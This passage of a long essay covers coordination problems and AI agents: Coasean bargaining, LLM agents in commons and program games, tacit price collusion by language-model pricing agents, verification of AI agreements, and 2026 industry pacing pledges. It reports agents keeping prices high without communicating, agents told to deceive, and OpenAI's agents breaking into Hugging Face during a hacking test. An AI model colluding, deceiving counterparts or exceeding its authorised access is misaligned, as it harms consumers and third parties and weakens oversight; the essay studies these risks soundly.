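Whether the new technology helped or did harm seems to depend on whom it connected. Phones in Kerala connected people who could both gain from a deal. Phones in African conflicts may have mainly connected members of the same armed group, while in Iraq they also connected civilians with soldiers who could act on what they heard. RTLM let the organisers of a genocide reach possible recruits, and their victims had no comparable way to answer. Similarly, in laboratory contests, talk within teams makes competition fiercer, while talk between teams makes it milder.

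*The Reach of Radio* (Armand, Atwell and Gomes, 2020) examined broadcasts that urged fighters in the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, to give up and go home. Like the Rwanda study, it used differences in reception caused by terrain, and it found that the broadcasts increased defections and reduced deaths. Here the messages went from one side of the conflict to the other, and they offered the fighters something that many of them probably wanted.

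Online contact across a social divide may also help. Asimovic and colleagues (2021) paid Facebook users in Bosnia and Herzegovina to deactivate their accounts for a week around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, those who left had a lower opinion of other ethnic groups than those who stayed. The effect seemed to depend on how ethnically mixed the users' surroundings were, so Facebook may have given some people contact they lacked in daily life.

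Messages from political opponents can backfire. Bail and colleagues (2018) paid American Twitter users to follow an automated account that shared their opponents' political messages. After a month, Republicans were substantially more conservative and Democrats were slightly more liberal, though the change among Democrats was not statistically significant. The messages came from politicians and commentators, who mostly write to please their own supporters and give readers on the other side little reason to change their minds.

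There is too little evidence to treat this pattern as a general rule. It comes from a handful of conflicts, and researchers proposed the explanation for the difference between Iraq and Africa after seeing the results. Iraq's government also had help from one of the world's best-equipped armies, which most governments facing a rebellion lack. The phone studies measure where people could make calls, not whom they called or what they said. Researchers could test the explanation better by rating how well governments can protect informants and act on tips, doing so before a phone network expands, and then checking whether violence falls where that ability is high and rises where it is low. They would need records of violence that do not depend on phones or the press.

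## Software agents that negotiate, cooperate and collude

Phones and radio carry messages, but people still have to do the bargaining themselves. AI agents, which are software that acts for someone with little supervision, could also do the bargaining. Supporters hope these agents will settle conflicts that are too small for anyone to negotiate over today.

### Coase's argument

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people can settle an externality by private agreement if bargaining takes little time or money and everyone knows who has which rights. Suppose a workshop's noise is worth $300 a month to its owner and costs each of 100 neighbours $5 a month. The neighbours could each pay him $4 a month, or $400 in total, to stop. He would gain $100 a month and each neighbour would gain $1.

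But the neighbours first have to find each other, agree on a price and collect the money. If this costs $10 per neighbour, they would spend $1,000 to gain $200 in total, so the noise continues. A deal is worthwhile only if bargaining costs less than $2 per neighbour.

If the neighbours have a right to quiet instead, the owner needs their permission. He would have to pay $500 for something worth $300 to him, so the workshop stays quiet without a deal. The table adds a case in which the noise is worth $600:

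| Bargaining cost per neighbour | $10 | $1.50 | $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Noise worth $300, owner has the right to make it** | Noise | Quiet | Quiet |
| **Noise worth $300, neighbours have a right to quiet** | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet |
| **Noise worth $600, owner has the right to make it** | Noise | Noise | Noise |
| **Noise worth $600, neighbours have a right to quiet** | Quiet | Quiet | Noise |

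When bargaining costs 10 cents, whether there is noise depends only on what the noise is worth, and the starting rights determine who pays.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could do much of the work of bargaining very cheaply, including learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that people keep to them. An agent can also hold many negotiations at once and continue them for months. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines a delivery truck's agent comparing the cost of a detour with a "clean air fee" payable to a street where a child has asthma. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

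### What cheap bargaining leaves unsolved

Making bargaining easier does not stop free-riding. An agent that served only one neighbour's interests would refuse to pay her $4 share and leave the others to pay for the quiet.

Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem. Suppose the noise is worth $600 to the owner, the neighbours have a right to quiet, and 99 of the 100 accept $5 each. The last one can demand up to $105. If two neighbours each demand $100, the total rises to $690 and the deal fails.

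Krier proposes a bargaining club in which each member privately enters the least she would accept, and software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer that pays everyone the same. He argues that exaggerating can only put the deal at risk. This is true if the owner has already fixed the payment. But if the club asks for the highest minimum that anyone entered, a neighbour who enters $5.90 instead of $5 raises her own payment, and the owner will still agree. Krier would also charge people a percentage of the loss they claim, which discourages exaggeration but penalises anyone whose loss really is large.

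Faster negotiation cannot fully solve this problem. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit both, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without a subsidy. Private information prevents this even if bargaining takes no time or money.

Compensation also attracts false claimants. Someone who registers ten fake neighbours could collect ten payments, so such a system would need to check that each claimant is a real and separate person. Shahidi and colleagues discuss iris scans as one option.

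Some people may also have better agents than others. Krier expects good agents to become as widely available as good phones, and suggests public funding for people who cannot afford one. But Shahidi and colleagues think an agent may negotiate better when it uses more computing power, which could let rich people buy an advantage when the stakes are high. A free agent may also serve the company that provides it. MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* points out that a user cannot tell whether her agent found the best offer or promoted a sponsored product.

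Easy bargaining also does not settle who should have the rights in the first place. Krier acknowledges that a poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash, even if the pollution does great harm. Krier would start with the rights set by existing law and leave any changes to democratic politics.

### Agents in test markets

In 2025, Microsoft researchers tested agents acting for customers and businesses in a simulated market called Magentic Marketplace. The best models came close to the optimal outcome when searching was easy, but all of them strongly favoured the first offer they received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. If real agents behaved this way, businesses would have a reason to spend money on speed, as trading firms do.

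Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models negotiate over consumer goods in *The Automated but Risky Game*. Results differed considerably between models, so a user's choice of agent affected the price she got. Some agents also spent too much or accepted unreasonable deals. These are laboratory results. Better models may make fewer such mistakes, but having a better agent than the other side could remain an advantage.

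Sellers and platforms may also learn to exploit shopping agents. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), Affonso (2026) found that sellers and platforms can, without any agreement, develop strategies that reinforce each other and harm consumers.

### Mediating between people who disagree

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) tested a language model as a mediator for small groups in Britain. Participants wrote their opinions on a political question. The model drafted statements that the whole group might support, and a second component predicted how each member would rank them. Members criticised the winning statement, and the model revised it.

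Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But the human mediators were other participants, not trained professionals. Participants also gave up nothing by supporting a statement, whereas they might by agreeing to a new road or a higher tax.

Krier goes further in a later proposal, suggesting that personal agents could learn citizens' values and look for political compromises on their behalf. This would save people time, but it could also remove much of the benefit of mediation. In Tessler's experiment, people could change their minds after reading a statement that took other views into account. An agent that negotiated from a fixed record of a person's opinions would not give that person the chance to reconsider them.

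### Programs that read each other

Programs can make a kind of commitment that people cannot, because others can inspect a program's code but not a person's intentions. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz used this idea to define program equilibrium, a set of programs that can read one another, where no player can gain by replacing only their own program.

Suppose each owner in the two-farm prisoner's dilemma hands the decision to a program that runs the filter only if the other farm's program is identical. Both farms then filter, and each earns $700. If one owner submits a different program, the neighbour's filter stays off and the owner who switched earns at most $600. Neither owner can gain by switching, even if they play only once.

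Requiring identical code is fragile, since one extra space in either program would end the cooperation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. A theorem in logic implies that two FairBots will both find the proof and cooperate, even though each one's decision depends on the other's.

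Readable code prevents cheating but doesn't settle how to divide the gains. One owner could submit a program that leaves his filter off 40 per cent of the time if the neighbour's program always filters, and all the time otherwise. If the neighbour accepts these terms, she earns an average of $620, compared with $600 if she refuses, and the first owner earns an average of $740. If both owners submit such a program, neither program always filters, so both filters stay off and each owner earns $600.

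Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read such programs. The models were given the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when meaningless strings replaced the names in the code. In games between programs written by versions of another model, Kimi K2, the versions instructed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents.

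These strategies were short scripts that could be read directly, but a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read this way. An agent would therefore have to hand its decision to a simpler program, and the other side would need to know that this program was the one running.

Other arrangements can produce cooperation without readable code. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent language models in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma. Without such arrangements, the models always defected. The two most effective arrangements were contracts and a mediator that could act for the players.

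With the farms, a contract could require a farm without a filter to pay its neighbour $150 if the neighbour filters. A farm that didn't filter while its neighbour did would then earn $650 instead of $800, so filtering becomes the dominant strategy. A mediator could run both filters if both farms let it decide. If only one farm does, the mediator would leave that farm's filter off. Letting the mediator decide is therefore safe, because a farm that does so would never filter alone.

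Repeated play helped the models less, especially when their partners kept changing. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which more successful models became more common, cooperation increased under the mechanisms. Selection can therefore favour cooperation if the rules make it profitable. But the experiments assumed completely reliable payments and mediators.

### Groups of models sharing a lake

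GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether groups of language models can preserve a shared resource. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each round, the agents choose how much to catch, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to the 100-tonne limit. The fishery collapses if less than 5 tonnes remain.

Five agents can each catch 10 tonnes a round indefinitely. If each takes 11, the lake holds 90 tonnes after one round, then 70, then 30, and the fourth round empties it. The group catches 195 tonnes, compared with 600 over twelve rounds if each agent had taken 10.

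Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested destroyed the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes this mainly to their failure to work out the long-term effects of their catches. Groups that could talk between rounds overused the resource less, and asking each agent to consider what would happen if everyone acted as it did also helped.

Better reasoning does not reliably make software agents cooperate. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not consistently produce cooperation, and capable models sometimes failed to coordinate even when coordinating required no sacrifice. A model that reasons better may preserve a shared resource such as a lake, or it may exploit the other agents' restraint for its own gain.

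In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents could also write laws as short programs and vote on them. The laws could fine an agent, redistribute fish or expel a member. In the hardest version, the lake could not feed all five. The agents readily drafted laws that would have saved the group by expelling members, but almost never passed them.

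### Pricing programs that keep prices high

Unlike restraint among fishers, which preserves the fish, restraint among sellers makes their customers pay more. Calvano and colleagues (2020) showed that simple programs can learn such restraint without being instructed to. Their programs used Q-learning, a method that tries out actions and records how much reward each one brings. In a simulated market, two of these programs settled on prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the other charged low prices for a while, and then both returned to high prices.

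Figures from *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) show why retaliation can sustain high prices. In a market of four firms, each unit costs 1 to produce, the competitive price is 1.33 and a monopolist would charge 2.05. If all four charge 2.05, each earns 0.20 a round. A firm that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34. But if its rivals then start a price war, each firm earns only 0.08 a round, so two rounds of low prices cost the firm more than it gained from its price cut.

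Q-learning programs need long training and competitors can easily exploit them, so some economists doubted that they would cause problems in practice. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that language models can keep prices high without such training. Two agents set prices for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. They could see past prices but could not send messages.

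The August 2026 version of the paper adds results for GPT-5.2. The model charged 1.79 on average, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 for a monopolist. Each unit cost 1 to produce, so the margin on each sale was 0.79 instead of 0.47. The higher price also reduced sales, so profits were only 22 per cent above the competitive level.

Small changes in the agents' instructions had a large effect on prices. In the original experiment with GPT-4, prices were lower when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a rival usually increases sales, but still above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues also replaced some agents' notes with a plan to avoid a price war, and those agents then charged more. The threat of retaliation therefore seems to be part of the cause of the high prices.

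Lee tested whether the pattern holds when competitors use different models. Agents based on small versions of Claude captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available to a monopolist, Gemini 72 per cent and DeepSeek 24 per cent. GPT agents captured none, because they raised prices so far that they lost too many customers. High prices alone therefore do not prove successful collusion.

Mixing the models did not reliably lower prices. Markets that included Gemini tended to be more collusive, because it started with high prices that the others could follow. But Gemini earned less than Claude or DeepSeek in mixed markets, because they charged slightly less and took some of its customers. A regulator that looked only at the most profitable firm could therefore miss the one that had led prices up.

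There is similar evidence from real markets. Lee reports that Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations and found that where two stations competed, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. The researchers had to infer when stations adopted the software from changes in how the stations set prices.

### What the law can reach

Antitrust law generally requires an agreement between competitors, so it deals more easily with shared software than with separate agents that learn to keep prices high. The US Justice Department accused RealPage, whose software recommends rents, of helping landlords share information. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage must stop using competitors' private data to generate real-time rent recommendations, according to Cooley's *Navigating Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Software* (2026). RealPage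 must also remove or change features that steer landlords towards similar rents, such as automatic acceptance of recommendations.

Justice Department official Daniel Glad warned in a May 2026 speech that companies may also face criminal charges if they knowingly use software that sets competitors' prices from non-public data, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOJ Antitrust official lays out criminal enforcement playbook for algorithmic pricing cases*. But A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools* notes that courts have not yet tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms. A 2015 case ended in a plea deal, and the department chose to bring a civil case over housing software.

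Neither approach clearly covers the agents in these experiments, which used no private data about their competitors and never communicated. Their owners might not know that the agents were keeping prices high. Telling an agent not to collude may not be enough. Lee reports that when Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) tried this with language models that chose how much to produce, the instruction did not reduce collusion, but an outside system that enforced the rule did.

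## Detecting cheating, enforcing agreements and the cost of central control

Pricing programs can keep prices high through the threat of retaliation. The same threat can sustain an agreement to slow a race, as long as the rivals expect to keep dealing with each other and they discover cheating soon enough.

Suppose two rivals each earn 3 a round while both keep an agreement and 1 a round after it breaks down. A rival that cheats alone earns 5 a round for *k* rounds, until the other discovers the cheating and stops cooperating for good. Each rival values a payoff in the next round at *d* times the same payoff now, where *d* is between 0 and 1. *d* is low for a rival that is impatient or thinks the rivalry may soon end.

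Keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. Cheating brings 5 in each of the first *k* rounds and 1 in every later round, which adds up to (5 − 4*d*ᵏ)/(1 − *d*). Cooperation therefore lasts if

*d*ᵏ ≥ 1/2

*d* has to be at least 0.5 if discovery takes one round, 0.84 if it takes four, and 0.94 if it takes twelve.

The sooner a race is likely to end, the faster rivals must detect cheating for an agreement to survive. Suppose each round lasts a month and the rivals discount the future only because someone might win the race and end it. If the chance of that is 5 per cent a month, an agreement can survive even if cheating goes unnoticed for 13 months, but at 20 per cent the rivals have to discover it within three.

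Monitoring also has to be accurate. If a sensor wrongly reports cheating in 5 per cent of rounds and each report ends cooperation for good, two honest rivals will lose their agreement after 20 rounds on average. Such mistakes do less damage when penalties start small, as they did in the communities Ostrom studied.

Quick discovery helps only if the victim can still respond. Suppose there is a probability *w* that cheating gives the cheater a permanent advantage, so that it keeps earning 5 a round even after its rival finds out. The condition becomes

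*d*ᵏ ≥ 1/(2(1 − *w*))

When *w* is 0.25 and detecting cheating takes one round, *d* must be at least 0.67. When *w* is 0.5 or more, no degree of patience is enough to sustain an agreement. A technology that shortens detection from four rounds to one therefore makes agreements easier to keep, but a weapon that could win a war in one surprise attack can make them impossible to keep.

### Why arms control is rare

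Inspections can also make a state easier to attack. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. They test the argument on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War.

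Suppose a treaty limits two states to 100 missiles each, and both hide their missiles to protect them from a first strike. Inspectors are equally likely to find any missile, legal or illegal, and can tell which is which. Each state wants a 90 per cent chance of catching a rival that has built enough extra missiles to matter:

| Extra missiles that would matter | Share of missiles inspectors must find | Legal missiles still hidden |
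|---|---|---|
| **20** | 11% | 89 |
| **5** | 37% | 63 |
| **2** | 68% | 32 |

If each state needs 70 hidden missiles to deter an attack, it can accept inspections that would catch 20 extra missiles, but not inspections sensitive enough to catch just five. Both states might sincerely want the treaty and still be unable to agree on how to check it.

New sensors and software can make arms control agreements easier or harder to reach. A tamper-proof tag that lets inspectors count missiles without learning where they are would improve verification with little loss of security. If satellites already show a rival where 37 of the missiles are, admitting inspectors who would find the same 37 reveals nothing new. This makes an agreement easier, though both states are less safe than before the satellites existed. Software that could work out the location of other bases from an inspector's photographs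 would make states less willing to admit inspectors. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* describes the danger that information collected to monitor an agreement may reveal other capabilities or targets.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examine technologies with both civilian and military uses. Inspectors need more access when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and that access reveals more secrets when the technology is part of many other military and economic activities. Cooperation is hardest when both conditions hold.

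Solving the technical problem may not be enough. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that adversaries must first be open to a deal, and that each side's wish for the best possible terms can prevent a deal that would benefit both.

### Checking an agreement on AI

AI has both features that make cooperation hard. A data centre used to train a dangerous model looks much the same from outside as one used to answer customers' questions, and an inspector inside could learn trade secrets, customers' data or military plans.

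Most verification proposals start with chips, because training an advanced model takes many thousands of them and only a few companies can make them. A register could record who owns each chip, and inspectors could look for undeclared data centres by their power use. Smuggled chips and chips sold before the register existed could still escape detection, and better software reduces the number of chips needed. Suppose a banned model takes 50,000 chips to train, and better methods cut that number by two-thirds each year. After two years it would take about 5,600, which would be much easier to hide.

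Counting chips does not reveal what they are used for. Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips should occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would then rerun parts of the training from the developer's records and check the results against the snapshots. Rerunning 30 random parts would expose the fraud 96 per cent of the time if a tenth of the record were false, but only 3 per cent of the time if one part in a thousand were false. The method also can't detect training on chips that inspectors don't know about.

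In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) describe six overlapping verification methods, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. A cheater would have to defeat several at once. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that some of the technology has not yet been built or thoroughly tested, and that it would need safeguards against abuse.

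Companies increasingly use AI agents to do AI research. An agent writing code for the next model uses chips in much the same way as one writing code for a customer, so a limit on such research would be harder to check than a limit on the size of a training run.

Inspectors could test the finished models instead. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says current tests are extremely likely to overlook important threats or fail to bring out everything a model can do. Testers can partly make up for this if they have advantages that attackers lack, such as permission to retrain the model to be dangerous. That works only if the developer can stop attackers from stealing the model and doing the same.

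In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers respond jointly to such tests. When one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses some of its work, the others learn of the failure and pause similar work, and all resume only after taking suitable precautions. This removes much of the competitive disadvantage of admitting a failure, because rivals have to pause too. But a developer can still avoid a pause by testing less thoroughly, so the scheme works better if an outside auditor chooses the tests.

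### The attempts of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask for a pause or commit themselves to anything, and they disagreed about what should follow. John Schulman of Thinking Machines preferred that companies design the tools before the government stepped in, while Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but would be better than a panicked response to a crisis. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν από τις ΗΠΑ συντονισμό για τον ρυθμό ανάπτυξης της AI* (2026) lists what an agreement would have to settle, including what triggers a slowdown,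 who certifies compliance and when the limits end.

That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. After further incidents, it announced a broader pause in September, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic, which in February had dropped its pledge to pause, also suspended some training that summer. Each company chose when to stop and resume. If a company had broken its own pause, this would have come to light only if the company or one of its employees disclosed it.

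On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a joint slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), citing the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing role in building its own successors (recursive self-improvement). First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes do in banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei acknowledges that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

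*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. But none of the endorsements specified a pace, so nobody could show that a release violated them. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

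An analyst quoted in TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that investors would be paying partly for its reputation for safety. That gives the company a motive to make such promises, but also a reason to keep them where investors can see. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* is more doubtful about self-regulation under commercial pressure. It contrasts scientists' restraint over DNA research in 1975 with Boeing's concealment of the 737 Max's limitations while it was trying to catch up with Airbus.

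Governments were less receptive. President Trump dismissed Amodei's concerns and said that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to TheWrap. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Even so, on 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue on AI. The channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit what either country builds, and neither side can check whether the other reports every incident.

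On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The commitments are voluntary, though Trump called them morally binding. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), each company promised strong internal controls, a team to run them, an independent outside auditor and an independent committee to oversee the team. At the signing, the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

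An auditor could notice if a company lacked the controls it had promised. But the company hires the auditor, and the accord sets no penalty if the auditor finds a problem. The accord also doesn't limit the pace of development, so a company could keep all its promises and still race its competitors.

### From embedded evaluators to a speed limit

Six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026). In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which outsiders could not easily have found out.

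Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies to companies as well as states. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the evaluators' work but says that, to protect their intellectual property, the laboratories have not given them the full access they promised. An evaluator who can read everything can catch more violations, but could also take a valuable method to a competitor. Contracts and security checks can reduce that risk between companies under the same legal system, but they would reassure a Chinese laboratory much less if it were asked to admit American evaluators.

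On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further. The government could block models it judged unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

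The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. If building a model took no time, a 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year and a 90-day wait would allow four. The shorter wait therefore gives people some time to study each model but would do little to slow a fully automated process. Safety research is exempt, so evaluators would have to judge whether work makes models safer or more capable, and much of it may do both.

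Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and says it used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues. Amodei calls the delay substantial because leading US laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

All of this binds only Anthropic, and only for as long as it chooses, whereas a law would also bind its American competitors. Punto Informatico thinks such a law is more likely under the new Democratic majority in Congress, though Trump could veto it. Mowshowitz doubts that required risk reports would achieve much on their own, since a company could write one version for the regulator and follow another. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei opposes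 the ban, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build superintelligent AI first.

On 3 December, administration officials met the accord's signatories and set dates for some of its commitments. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire their outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to hold the first meetings of their board committees by then. The deadlines make it easy to detect a company that fails to hire an auditor, but it will be much harder to tell whether an auditor sees anything important.

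### The case for central control

A legally enforced speed limit needs a regulator with the power to stop a company, much as the lake in Alexander's example needs a king. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei wrote pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects complicated rules to favour large companies that can afford many lawyers.

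Some dangers might require an authority far more powerful than an AI regulator. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might destroy any civilisation that discovers it, unless that civilisation is unusually well governed. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have built a nuclear weapon from simple materials. Some people would use such a weapon despite the consequences to themselves. Governments today can't reliably prevent crimes by individuals or small groups, and no world authority can reliably make states cooperate.

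If one person in a million tried, a world of 8 billion people would see 8,000 attempts. The police would have to stop all but about one in 76,000 attempts to have a 90 per cent chance that none succeeds. The threat of later punishment would not help, for the same reason that repeated play fails when a single act of cheating is decisive.

Bostrom therefore considers constant surveillance, in which everyone wears a device that records sound and video, and software alerts officials to suspicious behaviour. He also considers a much stronger system of global government to stop states from destroying each other. He does not recommend these measures now, and he recognises that they could make a tyranny permanent. He argues that if such a technology is coming and the world can't avoid developing it, survival may require powers that would otherwise be unacceptable.

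Errors would be a serious problem even if officials were honest. If the software wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would produce 8 million false alarms in Bostrom's world, or 1,000 for each real attacker. Officials would have to investigate every alarm or ignore some and risk disaster.

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander describes a trade-off between perfect coordination, which risks producing another Stalin, and complete freedom from authority, which leaves everyone stuck in every coordination trap. He admits the trade-off is hard but chooses central control by a superintelligence, which he calls a "Gardener".

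Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who shares much of Alexander's worry about AI, questions how readily this argument leads to seeking total power. The argument depends on factual claims that need checking, such as how much being good disadvantages a competitor and how well very intelligent agents would coordinate without a ruler. If that disadvantage is small, or if advanced agents can make reliable agreements, a Gardener may be unnecessary.

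Carlsmith also notices that the proposed remedy resembles the danger. People fear an AI that wants to control everything, yet the remedy is for someone with better values to do so first. Supporters can reply that values are what matters, and that using power to cure diseases is different from using it to kill. Carlsmith accepts that power can do good. But many people who sought power have said the same, and societies developed individual rights and checks and balances partly because they could not rely on rulers' good intentions. Advanced AI might give planners better information and so prevent the mistakes that ruined planned economies, but it would not make the planners trustworthy.

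Carlsmith criticises those who admire whatever wins, since what wins may be cruel or worthless. He does not conclude that people should let competition run its course.

Suppose competition carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and a world authority would cut it to 2 per cent. If a permanent tyranny would be half as bad as the catastrophe, the authority is worth having only if the chance of someone turning it into a tyranny is below 16 per cent. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the limit is 8 per cent. Nobody knows the probabilities, and the people who would run the authority have a reason to overstate the risk of catastrophe and understate the risk of tyranny.

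How much control a danger requires also depends on how many people could cause it. Preventing a weapon that anyone could make at home might mean watching everyone. As long as the most dangerous AI models need tens of thousands of specialised chips, inspectors can watch data centres and chip factories instead, and leave most people alone. This approach works less well as better methods reduce the number of chips required.

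Governments could also divide the power to act, for instance by requiring several countries to approve any order to shut down a data centre. This would make it harder for one ruler to seize the inspectorate, but it would also let a country that was cheating, or protecting an ally, delay the order until the banned model was finished.
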